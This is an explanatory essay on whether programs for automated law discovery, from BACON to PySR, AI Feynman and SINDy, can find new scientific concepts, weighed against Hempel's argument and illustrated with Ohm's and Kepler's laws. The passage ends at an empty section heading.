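# Evidence from automated law discovery on whether machines can find new scientific concepts

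## What counts as finding a new concept

Automated law discovery is the use of computer programs to find scientific laws in data. It began in the 1970s, when Herbert Simon, Pat Langley and their colleagues wrote programs that took in tables of measurements and returned equations. Since then, programs have recovered many laws of classical physics, and a few have produced formulas that nobody had written down before. Most of the work is rediscovery, in which a machine finds a law that people already knew. Rediscovery is a convenient test because the experimenter can check the answer. Critics object that finding what everyone already knows is not discovery, and Alai endorses this objection in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* (2004).

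Whether a program can find a new concept is a harder question than whether it can find a new formula in old concepts. Ohm's law shows the difference. In 1825 and 1826, Georg Ohm sent currents through wires of different metals, lengths and thicknesses. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that the current through a given wire is proportional to the battery's voltage, but that different wires may carry different currents at the same voltage. Suppose that voltages of 2, 4 and 6 drive currents of 1, 2 and 3 through one wire, and currents of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 through another. Voltage divided by current is always 2 for the first wire and 5 for the second.

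In the formula V / I = R, voltage and current are measured, and R is the resistance. No instrument on Ohm's bench measured resistance; he inferred it from a ratio that stayed constant for each wire and differed between wires. The concepts of voltage and current were also partly his. According to the preface of the English edition of Ohm's *Galvanic circuit investigated mathematically*, earlier writers had used the words "intensity" and "quantity" for electricity without an exact meaning, and Ohm defined electromotive force, current strength and resistance. Resistance is useful as a concept because it applies to new cases. Anyone who has found a wire's resistance with one battery can predict the current with any other battery, and when two wires are joined end to end, their resistances add.

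### The vocabulary

In this field, a law is a statement (usually an equation) of how some quantities depend on others across a whole class of cases. The quantities are its variables. *Scientific Variables* (Jantzen 2021) defines a variable more carefully as the possible states of a system, a set of labels for them (usually numbers), and a mapping from states to labels. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the numbers but not the variable, because both scales distinguish the same states. A theoretical term is a word, such as "electron", that occurs in a theory but not in the description of the observations the theory explains.

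Symbolic regression is one of the two main families of programs that look for laws. *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (Aguilar and Aguirre, 2025) defines it as "the computational inference of equations from data". Such a program searches for both the form of a formula and its constants, and tries to keep the formula short. Given columns for voltage, current and resistance, it will return V = IR, but it has no law to find if the resistance column is missing and the data are pooled from many unlabelled wires.

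A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. It ordinarily returns predictions, not an equation. Its latent representation is the set of internal numbers into which it compresses its input. For example, a network might predict current from only the name of a wire and the name of a battery. If the design allows one internal number per wire, that number must track resistance in a well-trained network. It may well be the logarithm of the resistance, or some odder function of it. By Jantzen's minimum condition it would still be the same variable, since it separates the wires in the same way. But the simple rule that resistances in series add doesn't hold for their logarithms, so someone who wanted that rule would still have to find the function that converts the number to resistance.

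The preference for short formulas and the limit of one number per wire are both forms of inductive bias, an assumption built into a learning system that makes it favour some explanations before it sees any data. Every system needs some inductive bias, because infinitely many formulas pass through any finite set of points. Researchers check the result on held-out data, which they keep from the system and use only for testing. Success on this data shows that the system has done more than memorise. It does not establish structural recovery, which means finding the true form of the law, because a polynomial can closely match a sine wave over a short range.

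### Hempel's claim

The best-known argument that no mechanical procedure can supply new concepts comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Scientific Inquiry*, a chapter of his *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966). Hempel rejected the idea that induction is a routine like long multiplication, with fixed steps that lead from observations to general principles. He pointed out that if such a routine existed, the cause of cancer would already have been known. He also thought none ever would exist, because theories use terms that don't appear in descriptions of the evidence. Theories of matter use terms such as "atom", "electron" and "psi-function", but a physicist can describe the evidence for them, such as gas spectra, tracks in cloud chambers and the proportions of chemical reactions, without those terms. A rule of discovery would have to produce the theory's new terms from a description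 of the evidence, and Hempel wrote that "no general mechanical rule of procedure can be expected to achieve this".

Hempel's example was the suction pump, which cannot lift water more than about 34 feet. Torricelli explained the limit by supposing that people live at the bottom of a sea of air, whose weight presses on the water in the well and pushes it up the pipe. Hempel asked what rule could have produced a hypothesis about a sea of air from the facts about pumps.

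Hempel did allow an exception. If someone measures the length of a copper rod at several temperatures, a mechanical rule can draw a curve through the points, and the curve counts as a hypothesis. But it contains no new term, only length and temperature. The procedure also relies on a prior guess that length depends on temperature alone. The same procedure fails for the volume of nitrogen in a cylinder with a movable piston, because that volume also depends on pressure. Whoever chose the variables had therefore already done part of the discovery. Symbolic regression is a much more powerful version of the copper-rod procedure, and Hempel's point applies to it whenever researchers choose the variables.

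Hempel's argument seems right about curve fitting, but on new terms he had examples and a strong expectation, not a proof. Jantzen rejects the conclusion and holds that a logic of discovery must exist, whether or not anyone can spell it out. One reason to agree with Jantzen is that the stock of conceivable new terms is unlimited, so blind guessing would almost never produce a useful one, yet scientists find them fairly often. This suggests that their guesses follow some method, but it doesn't show what the method is or that anyone could write it down as a program. Simon and Langley were more optimistic. They worked from the thesis that scientific thinking is ordinary problem solving applied to different and sometimes harder problems, as Battleday and Gershman (2024) describe it in *Artificial intelligence for science*.

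To refute Hempel, a machine would have to start from data described without the new term and follow a procedure that its makers had not shaped around the expected answer. It would have to produce a hypothesis containing a new term that no formula in the old terms could replace. The hypothesis should also predict held-out observations, since otherwise the new term serves no purpose. The procedure would have to work on many different problems, because Hempel denied that there was a *general* rule. A single success would not refute his claim, but it would make the claim less convincing.

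A program can discover a new law without finding a new concept. In 1991 a program called GOLEM produced rules that use the sequence of a protein's building blocks to predict how parts of it fold. The philosopher Donald Gillies counted these rules as new laws of nature. Alai doubts that they are, since they fail in about 20% of cases, and adds that such programs link known properties without reaching any unobserved level beneath them. Even if the rules are laws, they contain no new concept, because biochemists supplied every term in them.

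Resistance is harder to classify. In *Philosophical Foundations of Physics*, Carnap (1966) put Ohm's law among the empirical laws, along with the gas laws, because physicists can measure its quantities by fairly simple means. He reserved the name "theoretical" for laws about things like molecules and electrons, and he agreed with Hempel that generalising from observations never leads to them. By Carnap's classification, a program that inferred resistance would not have found a theoretical concept. Yet Carnap also said that the line between observable and unobservable is a matter of degree and that each author draws it where convenient. Resistance was easy to measure in 1966 because Ohm had defined it in the 1820s. Sorting results into "new term" and "no new term" is too coarse for cases like this, so it helps to distinguish several kinds of novelty.

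### Four kinds of novelty

**A composite variable** is a new quantity defined by a formula in measured ones, such as momentum, which is mass times velocity. Composites can make a law much easier to find and state. They can also shorten a description, as when an engineer, in Jantzen's example, replaces the pressures at many points in an engine cylinder with their average. But they are always dispensable, because "mass times velocity" can replace "momentum" everywhere with no loss except brevity. Jantzen argues that if science could introduce only composites, it would soon run out of novelty.

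**An intrinsic property** is a number attached to an object and inferred from how the object behaves. Resistance is one. Jantzen describes another, using a small lead sphere heated to 90 °C and dropped into a large tub of water at 20 °C. Its temperature T after a time t follows

T(t) = 20 + (90 − 20) · e^(−kt)

with k = 0.33 per second. An aluminium sphere obeys the same equation with k = 0.20. The form of the law has survived the change of sphere and the constant has not, so the natural move is to promote the constant to a property of the sphere. Jantzen takes this recipe from the psychologist William Rozeboom, and BACON.4, a program that Langley, Simon and colleagues had running by 1980, used a version of it to get from the names of wires to their conductance (the inverse of resistance). The recipe has limits. Fuel consumption and acceleration are related differently in a car and in a rocket,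 but there is no dial on a car that would turn it into a rocket. Somebody, or some further procedure, has to judge that two objects are of the same kind before the difference between them can count as a property.

**A hidden variable or entity** is an unmeasured quantity or thing that must be assumed to make sense of the observations. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. Ohm assigned numbers to wires he already had, but Le Verrier had to propose a new object. Hempel's electrons are also hidden entities.

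**A new framework** is a change in the mathematical language used to state laws. In Newton's theory, a force of gravity pulls on planets. General relativity replaces that force with curved spacetime, which can't be done by adding a term to Newton's equation. Mass curves spacetime, and a planet follows the straightest path that the curved geometry allows.

In the perspective article *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (July 2026), Shalyt, Regev and colleagues sort discoveries in physics differently, by type of result. The table gives some of their examples.

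| Category | What is new | Human examples | AI examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | solution or capability | transistors, photonic devices | prediction of protein folding and weather |
| B | equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Higgs mechanism | a formula for dark matter concentration, found by symbolic regression |
| C | mathematical framework | calculus, field theory | ? |

The question mark is theirs. They write that no AI has yet made a Category C discovery. They think current systems lack the judgment to tell which new ideas are worth the effort of working out, rather than creativity. They cite recent AI results in mathematics, including a disproof of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, as evidence that machines can make moves no expert expected, and they say new ideas are easy to find in a large enough search space. Whether a machine could make a change of theory like Einstein's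 is still disputed.

The two schemes match only at the top, where a new framework is a Category C discovery. A Category A result may involve no new concept. Category B includes both a formula built entirely from columns that researchers supplied and the Higgs mechanism, which introduced a new field and a new particle. The discovery of Neptune would probably be closer to A, because the planet was a new solution to Newton's laws and left them unchanged. Shalyt and colleagues warn that their categories overlap. General relativity is clearly C, while the Schwarzschild metric, the solution of its equations that revealed black holes, is technically closer to A. So an AI result listed under "new law" may or may not include a concept that the machine contributed.

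### Three questions for any system

What did its makers give it? What did it add? Who recognised the addition as meaningful?

The answer to the first question is usually longer than it looks, because it includes the choice of variables, the operations a formula may contain, the inductive bias and, for a language model, every textbook in the training data. Battleday and Gershman separate the "easy" problem of solving a scientific question that has already been set from the "hard" problem of posing one. Aguilar and Aguirre apply the distinction to symbolic regression and neural networks, and conclude that researchers have built these methods for the easy problem, while new concepts tend to come with the hard one. Finding Ohm's law can involve either problem, depending on the data. If the table has a column headed "resistance", the program only has to find a multiplication. If the table lists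 the names of the wires instead, the program has to come up with the concept of resistance. If the data were film of a compass needle, it would have to come up with the concept of current as well.

A rough test for the second question is to delete the new term and try to restate the law in the old ones. The new term passes if the old ones can't fully replace it. Momentum fails. Resistance passes in a weak sense, since each value is just a ratio of two readings, but the idea that the ratio belongs to the wire and will hold with the next battery goes beyond the readings. An unseen planet passes easily.

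People tend to skip the third. BACON.4 arrived at the atomic weights by working on the proportions in which elements combine, but Alai points out that it had found only numbers, which a reader must know atomic chemistry to recognize as weights of atoms. He has a similar complaint about conductance, which the program identified by a single effect, with no account of its nature or causes. This is a little like saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Ohm, by contrast, began by asking how a wire's length, thickness and metal affect its ability to conduct, and he arrived at his law through the experiments he did to answer that question.

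The same doubt applies to neural networks. Suppose a physicist plots a number computed inside a network against the known resistance of each wire and gets a straight line. The network has produced a quantity that its makers did not supply, but the physicist had to know about resistance already to make the comparison. No such comparison is possible for a concept that nobody has yet, so the number's value would have to be tested in another way, for instance by using it to predict the behavior of circuits unlike any in the training data.

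## Searching for a formula when the variables are given

A symbolic regression program starts from a table. Each row is one observation, the last column is the quantity to explain, and the other columns are the variables that may explain it. The researcher also supplies a list of building blocks, such as addition, multiplication, square root and sine. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) defines the search space as every function that can be made by combining the variables and building blocks, using each any number of times. So the researcher's list determines in advance which formulas the program can return.

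That still leaves a great many formulas, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. The methods below differ mainly in how they avoid evaluating most of them.

### Breeding formulas

Programs usually store a formula as a tree. In the tree for V / (R₁ + R₂), the current through two resistors in series, the division sign sits at the top with two branches. One branch ends in V, and the other leads to a plus sign with R₁ and R₂ below it, making five nodes in all. A mutation changes one part of a tree, for example by turning the plus sign into a multiplication sign. A crossover swaps a branch of one tree with a branch of another. Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised around 1990, starts with random trees, alters them in these two ways, and tends to keep the ones that fit the data better.

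PySR is a widely used open-source program of this kind. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) gives its default settings as 40 separate populations of 1,000 formulas each. At each step the program draws a few formulas at random from a population, usually picks the fittest, and makes an altered copy. The copy replaces the oldest formula rather than the worst, which keeps the population from settling too early on one type of formula. After many such steps the program simplifies the algebra and tunes the numerical constants with an ordinary optimiser. It doesn't simplify more often because a useless formula can be one change away from a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but one mutation turns it into x·x − x·y.

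A longer formula can nearly always fit a little better, if only by fitting the noise. PySR therefore returns a list with the most accurate formula it has found at each length. For noisy readings from the two resistors, the list might start with V alone, which fits badly, and improve with V / R₁. At five nodes it would reach V / (R₁ + R₂), after which extra nodes would barely improve the fit. The researcher then chooses a formula from the list. By default, PySR measures length by counting nodes, but users can set their own measure. Cranmer allows this because a dilogarithm (a special function) looks ordinary to a particle physicist and very strange to someone who studies fluids. "Simple" here partly means "familiar in this field", so the preference for short formulas can carry some of the field's existing knowledge into the search.

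### AI Feynman

Genetic programming works by gradual improvement, and it struggles when the parts of the right formula are no use separately. If the answer is a ratio, a correct numerator with a wrong denominator may fit no better than nonsense. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, took another approach. They noticed that formulas in physics tend to have properties that random formulas lack, such as consistent units and symmetries, and they wrote a program that uses these properties to break a problem into smaller ones. Their worked example is Newton's law of gravity, for two bodies at any two points in space:

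F = G m₁ m₂ / ((x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²)

The table's nine input columns are two masses, six coordinates and Newton's constant, G. The value of G changes from row to row because Udrescu and Tegmark drew nearly all their inputs at random between 1 and 5.

The first step is dimensional analysis. Both sides of a physical equation must have the same units, so it's always possible to rewrite the equation in terms of ratios that have no units. The program does this with linear algebra on a table of units, which the researchers supply. The nine inputs become six: a = m₂/m₁, b = x₂/x₁, c = y₂/x₁, d = y₁/x₁, e = z₂/x₁ and f = z₁/x₁. The force becomes F divided by G m₁²/x₁². In these variables the law is

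F′ = a / ((b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²)

although the program has only the table of numbers at this point, not the formula.

Next it tries to fit a polynomial of degree four or less, which fails because the law is a ratio. Then it tries brute force, testing every string of symbols in order of length. That works well on short formulas, but this one is too long.

The program then trains a neural network to predict F′ from the six inputs. To test whether only the difference between c and d matters, the program has to raise both by the same amount and see whether F′ changes. The table will rarely contain two rows that differ in just this way, so the program queries the network, where a physicist would run another experiment. F′ does not change, and the program replaces c and d with a single variable g = c − d. The same test on e and f gives h = e − f. After each simplification, the program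 starts again from the beginning with the smaller table.

Four inputs are now left, and the program tests for separability, meaning that the function splits into parts with no variables in common. If a function of u and v is a product of a function of u and a function of v, then for any fixed values p and q

f(u, v) = f(u, q) · f(p, v) / f(p, q)

The network can check this too. Here a separates from b, g and h, so the program splits the problem in two. The polynomial fit solves the first part, which is just a. It fails on the second part until the program inverts it, which gives (b − 1)² + g² + h², a polynomial of degree two. Multiplying the parts together and restoring the units gives Newton's law. The run took about 100 minutes and needed a million data points. The program could find the law only if random errors were no larger than about a hundred-thousandth of the typical force.

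Udrescu and Tegmark tested the program on 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, with a limit of two hours of computing time for each, and it recovered all of them. The best earlier software, Eureqa, a commercial genetic programming tool known for a claim to have found conservation laws, recovered 71 (the paper's conclusion gives 68). But Udrescu and Tegmark had tuned their program on these same equations and call them a training set. A fairer test is the set of 20 harder equations that they chose after fixing the settings. Their program recovered 18 of these and Eureqa recovered 3. One of the program's two failures was a formula from electrostatics that brute force would have needed about 100 times the age of the universe to reach. The notation contributed to this failure, because the constant 4π alone took up seven symbols and would have disappeared if the researchers had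 written the problem with Coulomb's constant in place of 1/(4πε).

AI Feynman scored much lower on later tests. According to *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025), the original sampling ranges are unrealistic. A revised set called SRSD-Feynman uses realistic ranges and gives physical constants their real values, which the program must find as numbers. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) reprints results for that set, in which AI Feynman found the right formula for 30% of the easy equations, 2.5% of the medium ones and 2% of the hard ones, or 11 of 120 overall. Part of the drop probably comes from the constants, since the 2019 program had no general way to tune numbers inside a formula.

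Splitting problems up still looks like a sound idea. *DeepPySR* (2026) reports that plain PySR does not reach the exact answer on a seven-input version of the same gravity equation when given 1,000 noise-free data points.

### Sparse regression

Many laws describe how a system changes from moment to moment. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced a method for these called SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. It rests on one equation:

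Ẋ = Θ(X) Ξ

X is a table of measurements with one row for each moment, and Ẋ holds the rates of change at the same moments. Θ(X) is the library, a wider table with one column for every term that might appear in the law, such as x, xy or z². Ξ holds the coefficients. "Sparse" means that nearly all the coefficients should be zero, on the assumption that real laws have few terms.

Brunton and colleagues demonstrated it on the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

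dx/dt = σ(y − x)
dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − βz

Their library contained the polynomials in x, y and z up to the fifth degree. That makes 56 terms, including the constant, so the three equations have 168 possible coefficients. Only seven of these are nonzero in the true law. The algorithm fits all the coefficients by ordinary least squares, sets every one below a chosen threshold to zero, refits the rest, and repeats until nothing changes. It found the right seven terms, with coefficients within 0.03% of the true values. This takes far less computation than breeding trees, because each round only solves a set of linear equations.

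Although the equations have the right form, the Lorenz system is chaotic, so even an error of 0.03% eventually ruins predictions of its state.

The user chooses the library and the threshold, so Brunton and colleagues are too generous when they describe the method as free of assumptions about the form of the equations. *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018) states more carefully that someone must have measured the correct variables and that the library must be rich enough to express the law. But a richer library isn't always better. On a simple linear system with three variables, SINDy found the right equations from a library of second- or third-degree polynomials but had trouble when Brunton and colleagues added the fourth and fifth degrees.

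SINDy's most impressive example concerns the flow of a fluid past a cylinder, where whirls break away behind the cylinder in a regular rhythm. Experts had taken about 30 years to work out the form of the equations. SINDy found equations of that form from simulated data, but it was given three variables instead of the 292,500 numbers that describe each moment of the simulation. Two of the variables came from a standard technique for compressing data. The third, called the shift mode, came from the earlier paper in which researchers had solved the problem. When the training data left out the flow's approach to its steady rhythm, SINDy wrongly returned cubic terms. A later extension, *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019), uses a neural network to learn the variables as well.

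### What the user has already decided

Kepler's ellipse is a good place to see how much the columns can contain. Udrescu and Tegmark open their paper with Kepler's struggle to fit the orbit of Mars, and they list the ellipse among the equations their program recovered. The formula in their harder set is

r = d(1 − α²) / (1 + α cos(θ₁ − θ₂))

Here r is the distance from the Sun, d is the size of the orbit, α is its eccentricity (how elongated it is) and the θs are angles measured at the Sun. The program received all of these as columns of data. Kepler started with directions in the sky, seen from a moving Earth. He had to work out distances from the Sun, and he did not have the eccentricity of an ellipse because he had yet to discover that the orbit was one. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) applies the program to the Moon's motion and lists as a limitation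 that automated symbolic regression still relies on experts to prepare the data, especially to choose the coordinate system.

In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to use their knowledge of the system to choose the building blocks for formulas. Too short a list can exclude the true law, while too long a list makes the search unmanageable or leads to formulas that fit the noise. They doubt that symbolic regression will find new fundamental laws on the scale of general relativity. They expect more from fields such as astrophysics and materials science, where scientists know the underlying physics but cannot derive the large-scale behaviour from it.

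### How hard the search is

Virgolin and Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard, as researchers had long assumed. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem, because it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The proof uses the puzzle of deciding whether a set of whole numbers can add up to a given target when each number may be used any number of times. With 6, 10 and 15, one can make 31, using one of each, but not 29. Computer scientists already knew that this puzzle is hard in general. Virgolin and Pissis turn it into a regression problem with a single row of data, where 6, 10 and 15 are the inputs, the target is the output, and formulas can use only addition. A formula fits perfectly exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast program for symbolic regression would also solve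 the puzzle quickly. A variant with a second row of data shows that the problem is still hard when formulas may contain arbitrary constants. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) argues that this proof has a notable limitation and reaches the same conclusion by a different method.

The theorem is about the worst case, and a single row of data with only addition allowed is nothing like a problem in physics. AI Feynman relies on this difference by exploiting the symmetries of real laws. When Udrescu and Tegmark tested it on rather arbitrary formulas that mostly lacked those symmetries, its success rate fell to 66.7%, compared with 48.9% for Eureqa.

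Noise sets a different kind of limit, which no amount of computing removes. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, score a formula by the length of the message needed to write down the formula and then the data's departures from it. A good formula pays for its own length by making the departures small. As the noise grows, the departures become large whatever the formula, and at some point the true law no longer earns its keep against a trivial one such as "y is constant". They estimate that this happens when the typical size of the noise reaches

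s ≈ √( N⟨δ²⟩ / (2Δ + (k − 1) log N) )

N is the number of data points, and ⟨δ²⟩ measures how much the true law varies over the range of the data. Δ is how much longer the true formula is than the trivial one, and k is the number of constants in it. Longer laws are therefore harder to recover from noisy data. Four times as much data roughly doubles the noise level at which the search can still find the true law, so with enough data the law is always recoverable in principle.

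Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues checked this with artificial data from known formulas. For one formula and 100 data points, a rival sometimes scored better than the true formula once the noise passed about 0.6, and nearly always did once it passed 2. The estimate is an upper bound, since some other rival may overtake the true law before the trivial one does. Above the threshold, the winning formula was wrong but still predicted new data about as well as the noise allowed. They conclude that beyond this point no method can identify the law from the data alone. This conclusion doesn't cover a scientist who also has a theory about what the law should look like.

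### Current results

The standard benchmark for these programs is SRBench, which William La Cava and colleagues set up in 2021. It has 130 problems with known answers. *SysBio-SR* (2026) counts 116 from the Feynman set and 14 from a collection of systems that change over time, named after the mathematician Steven Strogatz. For the revised version, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, ran 25 methods 30 times each on 24 datasets, and no single method performed best across all of them. Half of the datasets concern scientific laws, and several of these use historical measurements, including Kepler's, which has six rows.

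Recent scores on the older problems look high, but how high depends on what one counts. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for, where 1 is perfect. *MorphingNet* (2026) reports an R² above 0.999 on 97% of the 130 problems when the data contain no noise. Its formulas had a median of 59 operations and 216 constants before a further step that tries to recover the structure. Newton's law, written out in full with all nine inputs, needs only about a dozen operations and no fitted constants. At the highest noise level tested, the share of problems with an R² above 0.999 fell to 70% overall and to 17% on the Strogatz problems.

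Exact recovery is rarer than good prediction. *SRCO* (2026) reran two leading genetic programs, Operon and PySR, on 120 Feynman equations. Operon passed the 0.999 mark on 58% of them but found the true formula for only 40%. PySR passed the mark on 43% and found the true formula for 36%. *InsightSR* (2026), which uses a language model to guide the search, reports exact recovery of 95% of the original 100 equations. But these equations are in many textbooks, so the language model may have recalled some of the answers.

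### Building a law in stages

All these programs look for the whole formula at once or divide it up only by fixed tests. Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, argue that science instead builds laws out of intermediate quantities that are meaningful on their own. After dimensional analysis, their method, Chain of Symbolic Regression, uses PySR to find a few new quantities, each a formula in the existing ones, such that a polynomial in the new quantities predicts the output. The new quantities become the inputs for the next round, usually with fewer of them each time. A separate search looks for combinations that stay constant across all the data.

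For heat flow in a fluid warmed from below, the method started from six measured quantities and found the Prandtl number and the Grashof number, then their product, the Rayleigh number. All three are standard in the field. For the melting of metal by a laser, it produced a quantity that compares how fast a material spreads heat with how much heat it stores. Xia and Zhang had not seen this quantity in earlier work, and they used it to correct the usual formula for the depth of the hole. The correction raised R² only from 0.977 to 0.982, but it reduced the largest errors for aluminium by about 43%.

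Their main demonstration retraces the path from Kepler to Newton, using data on the solar system's planets, exoplanets and double stars. The inputs were the two masses, the distance R and the orbital period T, and the output was the force. The method extracted the reduced mass, mM/(m + M), from the data on double stars and exoplanets. This quantity lets physicists treat two orbiting bodies as if only one were moving. The method also found a general form of Kepler's third law, and combining the two results gives the law of gravity.

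This is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody measures the force between two stars, so Xia and Zhang calculated it from the motion with Newton's second law. They correctly point out that this doesn't assume the law of gravity. But for two bodies circling each other, a calculation from these inputs gives the reduced mass times 4π²R/T², so the search was probably recovering the formula used to calculate the force. Kepler's third law has less of this problem, or none, although astronomers commonly use that law to find the masses of double stars. Xia and Zhang also write that the method can only relate concepts people have already specified, such as force, and cannot generate new ones.

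### Which steps create a variable

Several of these steps produce quantities that were not in the original table. Dimensional analysis produces ratios such as m₂/m₁, and the symmetry test produces differences such as y₂ − y₁ (divided by x₁). Separation produces sub-functions, and in the gravity example one of them is the inverse square of the distance, up to a factor of x₁². All of these are composite variables, as are the reduced mass and the Rayleigh number. A search of this kind can return nothing else, because it builds every part of every formula from the columns and the building blocks.

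The data table has no column for a hidden entity. If astronomers had given such a program the positions of Uranus and the known planets, it could have returned a complicated formula for Uranus's irregular motion, but no expression in the search space refers to the position of a body that isn't in the table. The program can't find a new framework either, because the researcher chooses the mathematical building blocks beforehand. Udrescu and Tegmark left out every equation with a derivative or an integral, which excludes most fundamental laws as they are usually stated.

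Intrinsic properties come closest to new concepts. The Feynman set already includes them, with columns for capacitance and spring stiffness. But in Xia and Zhang's last example, a search for a law of air resistance at very high speeds, the same formula with three adjustable constants fitted both a sharp cone and a blunt body. The constants were 2.24, −3.09 and 2.42 for the cone and 2.42, −2.35 and 3.68 for the blunt body. Xia and Zhang interpret the larger third constant as the blunt body's greater pressure drag, which makes it a property of the shape. The program only fitted the two sets of numbers and had no rule like BACON.4's for treating such constants as properties.

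## Programs that define new terms by rule

BACON.4, which has a rule for turning constants into properties, is one of a series of programs, starting with BACON.1, that Langley, Simon and their colleagues built from the late 1970s on. BACON is a much weaker search program than PySR, but it works mainly by defining new terms. It treats each new term exactly like a measured quantity, so it can use one term to define the next.

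### Products, ratios and Kepler's third law

*Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) lists BACON's three simplest rules. If two quantities rise together, BACON defines their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it defines their product. If a quantity stays nearly constant, it proposes a law that the quantity always has that value.

These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to its orbital period. In the table below, D is the planet's distance as a multiple of Earth's, and P is its period in years.

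| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

D and P rise together, so the program defines D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them to get D³/P². The values of D³/P² all stay within about 0.2% of 1, so the program applies its third rule and states a law. The user sets how much a term can vary and still count as constant. Miller and Banerjee (2025) rebuilt the program in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, and their version reaches the same law by a slightly longer route, through D²/P².

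Most laws involve more than two quantities, and for these BACON varies one at a time. With a gas, it first changes only the pressure P and finds that 1/V = aP, where V is the volume. At another temperature the same law holds with a different a. The program then treats a as a new column of data and finds that it is related to the temperature T by 1/a = bT + c. It repeats the procedure with different amounts of gas, N, and finds that b and c are both proportional to N. The constants of proportionality are 8.32 and about 2,271. Dividing the second by the first gives 273, which puts absolute zero at −273 °C. BACON's output therefore implies the value of absolute zero, but a reader has to think of doing the division and know what the result means.

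### From names to numbers

BACON.4 added a rule for columns that contain names instead of numbers. *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws* (Langley, Bradshaw and Simon, 1982) works through Ohm's law with BACON.5, which kept the rule. The table has three batteries (A, B and C) and three wires (X, Y and Z), identified only by name. The only numerical column is the current, which the researchers calculated from Ohm's law instead of measuring.

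| Battery | Current in X | Current in Y | Current in Z | Current ÷ stored value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.4763 | 4.8763 | 3.0590 | 1 |
| B | 3.9781 | 5.5803 | 3.5007 | 1.1444 |
| C | 5.5629 | 7.8034 | 4.8952 | 1.6003 |

With battery A, the current changes from wire to wire. The program can't divide a current by a wire's name, so it defines a new property of wires and stores the three currents as its values. At this stage the property predicts the current perfectly but adds no information, because its values are the currents themselves.

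With battery B, the program compares the new currents with the stored values. Each current is 1.1444 times the stored value for that wire. With battery C, the multiplier is 1.6003. The definition did not guarantee a common multiplier for each battery, since switching batteries could have raised the current in wire X and lowered it in wire Y. The stored values therefore describe a property of the wires that carries over from one battery to the next. Physicists call this property conductance, and here its unit depends on battery A. The stored value for wire X, 3.4763, is the voltage the researchers gave battery A (4.613) divided by the resistance they gave wire X (1.327).

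The multipliers also vary with the name of the battery, so the program applies the rule again to define voltage as a property of batteries. The resulting law relates three quantities, although the program started with only one measured quantity.

The rule can fail because some properties belong to pairs of things. The coefficient of friction, for instance, depends on both surfaces in contact. BACON.5 therefore reuses stored values only if they are linearly related to the new ones, and otherwise keeps them tied to the conditions in which it found them. This check also gives some protection against irrelevant labels. If the table had recorded the day of the week instead of the wire, the rule would have defined a property of days, and the next readings would probably have shown the property to be useless.

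The same method gave specific heat, the property that determines how much a substance warms for a given amount of heat. Langley and Zytkow give relative values of 1 for water, 0.456 for alcohol and 0.0332 for mercury. For chemistry, the researchers added a rule that checks values for a common divisor before storing them. One table gave the weight of each element in a reaction, divided by the volume of the compound produced. Hydrogen had values of 0.0892 in water and 0.1338 in ammonia, which are 2 and 3 times the common divisor, 0.0446. The divisor was 0.715 for oxygen and 0.625 for nitrogen. Dividing these by hydrogen's 0.0446 gives about 16 and 14, the atomic weights of oxygen and nitrogen relative to hydrogen. Alai's objection to BACON.4's atomic weights applies here too.

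Langley and Zytkow say that every term BACON defines is eliminable, meaning it can be replaced with directly observable quantities. They consider this a virtue because it keeps the laws testable, and they think a discovery method should introduce other kinds of terms only as a last resort. BACON is therefore poor evidence against Hempel's claim about theoretical terms, but better evidence against the weaker claim that a program can only fit curves to the variables it receives.

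Two other programs of the 1980s came a little closer to finding unobserved quantities. Zytkow's FAHRENHEIT extended BACON by searching for the limits within which a law holds and defining those limits as new terms. In one run it mixed mercury with water at 30 °C and found a linear law for the final temperature, which held only if the mercury started between −18 °C and 142 °C. At those two starting temperatures, the law gives final temperatures of almost exactly 0 °C and 100 °C, the freezing and boiling points of water. The program had located the two changes of state as limits of its law, but it had no concept of ice or steam. COPER, which Mieczyslaw Kokar described in 1986, used the units of the known quantities to check whether the list of variables was complete. If the units could not be made to balance, it searched for additional, unobserved terms. This method can detect that something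 is missing, though units alone can't show what it is.

### Who chose the columns

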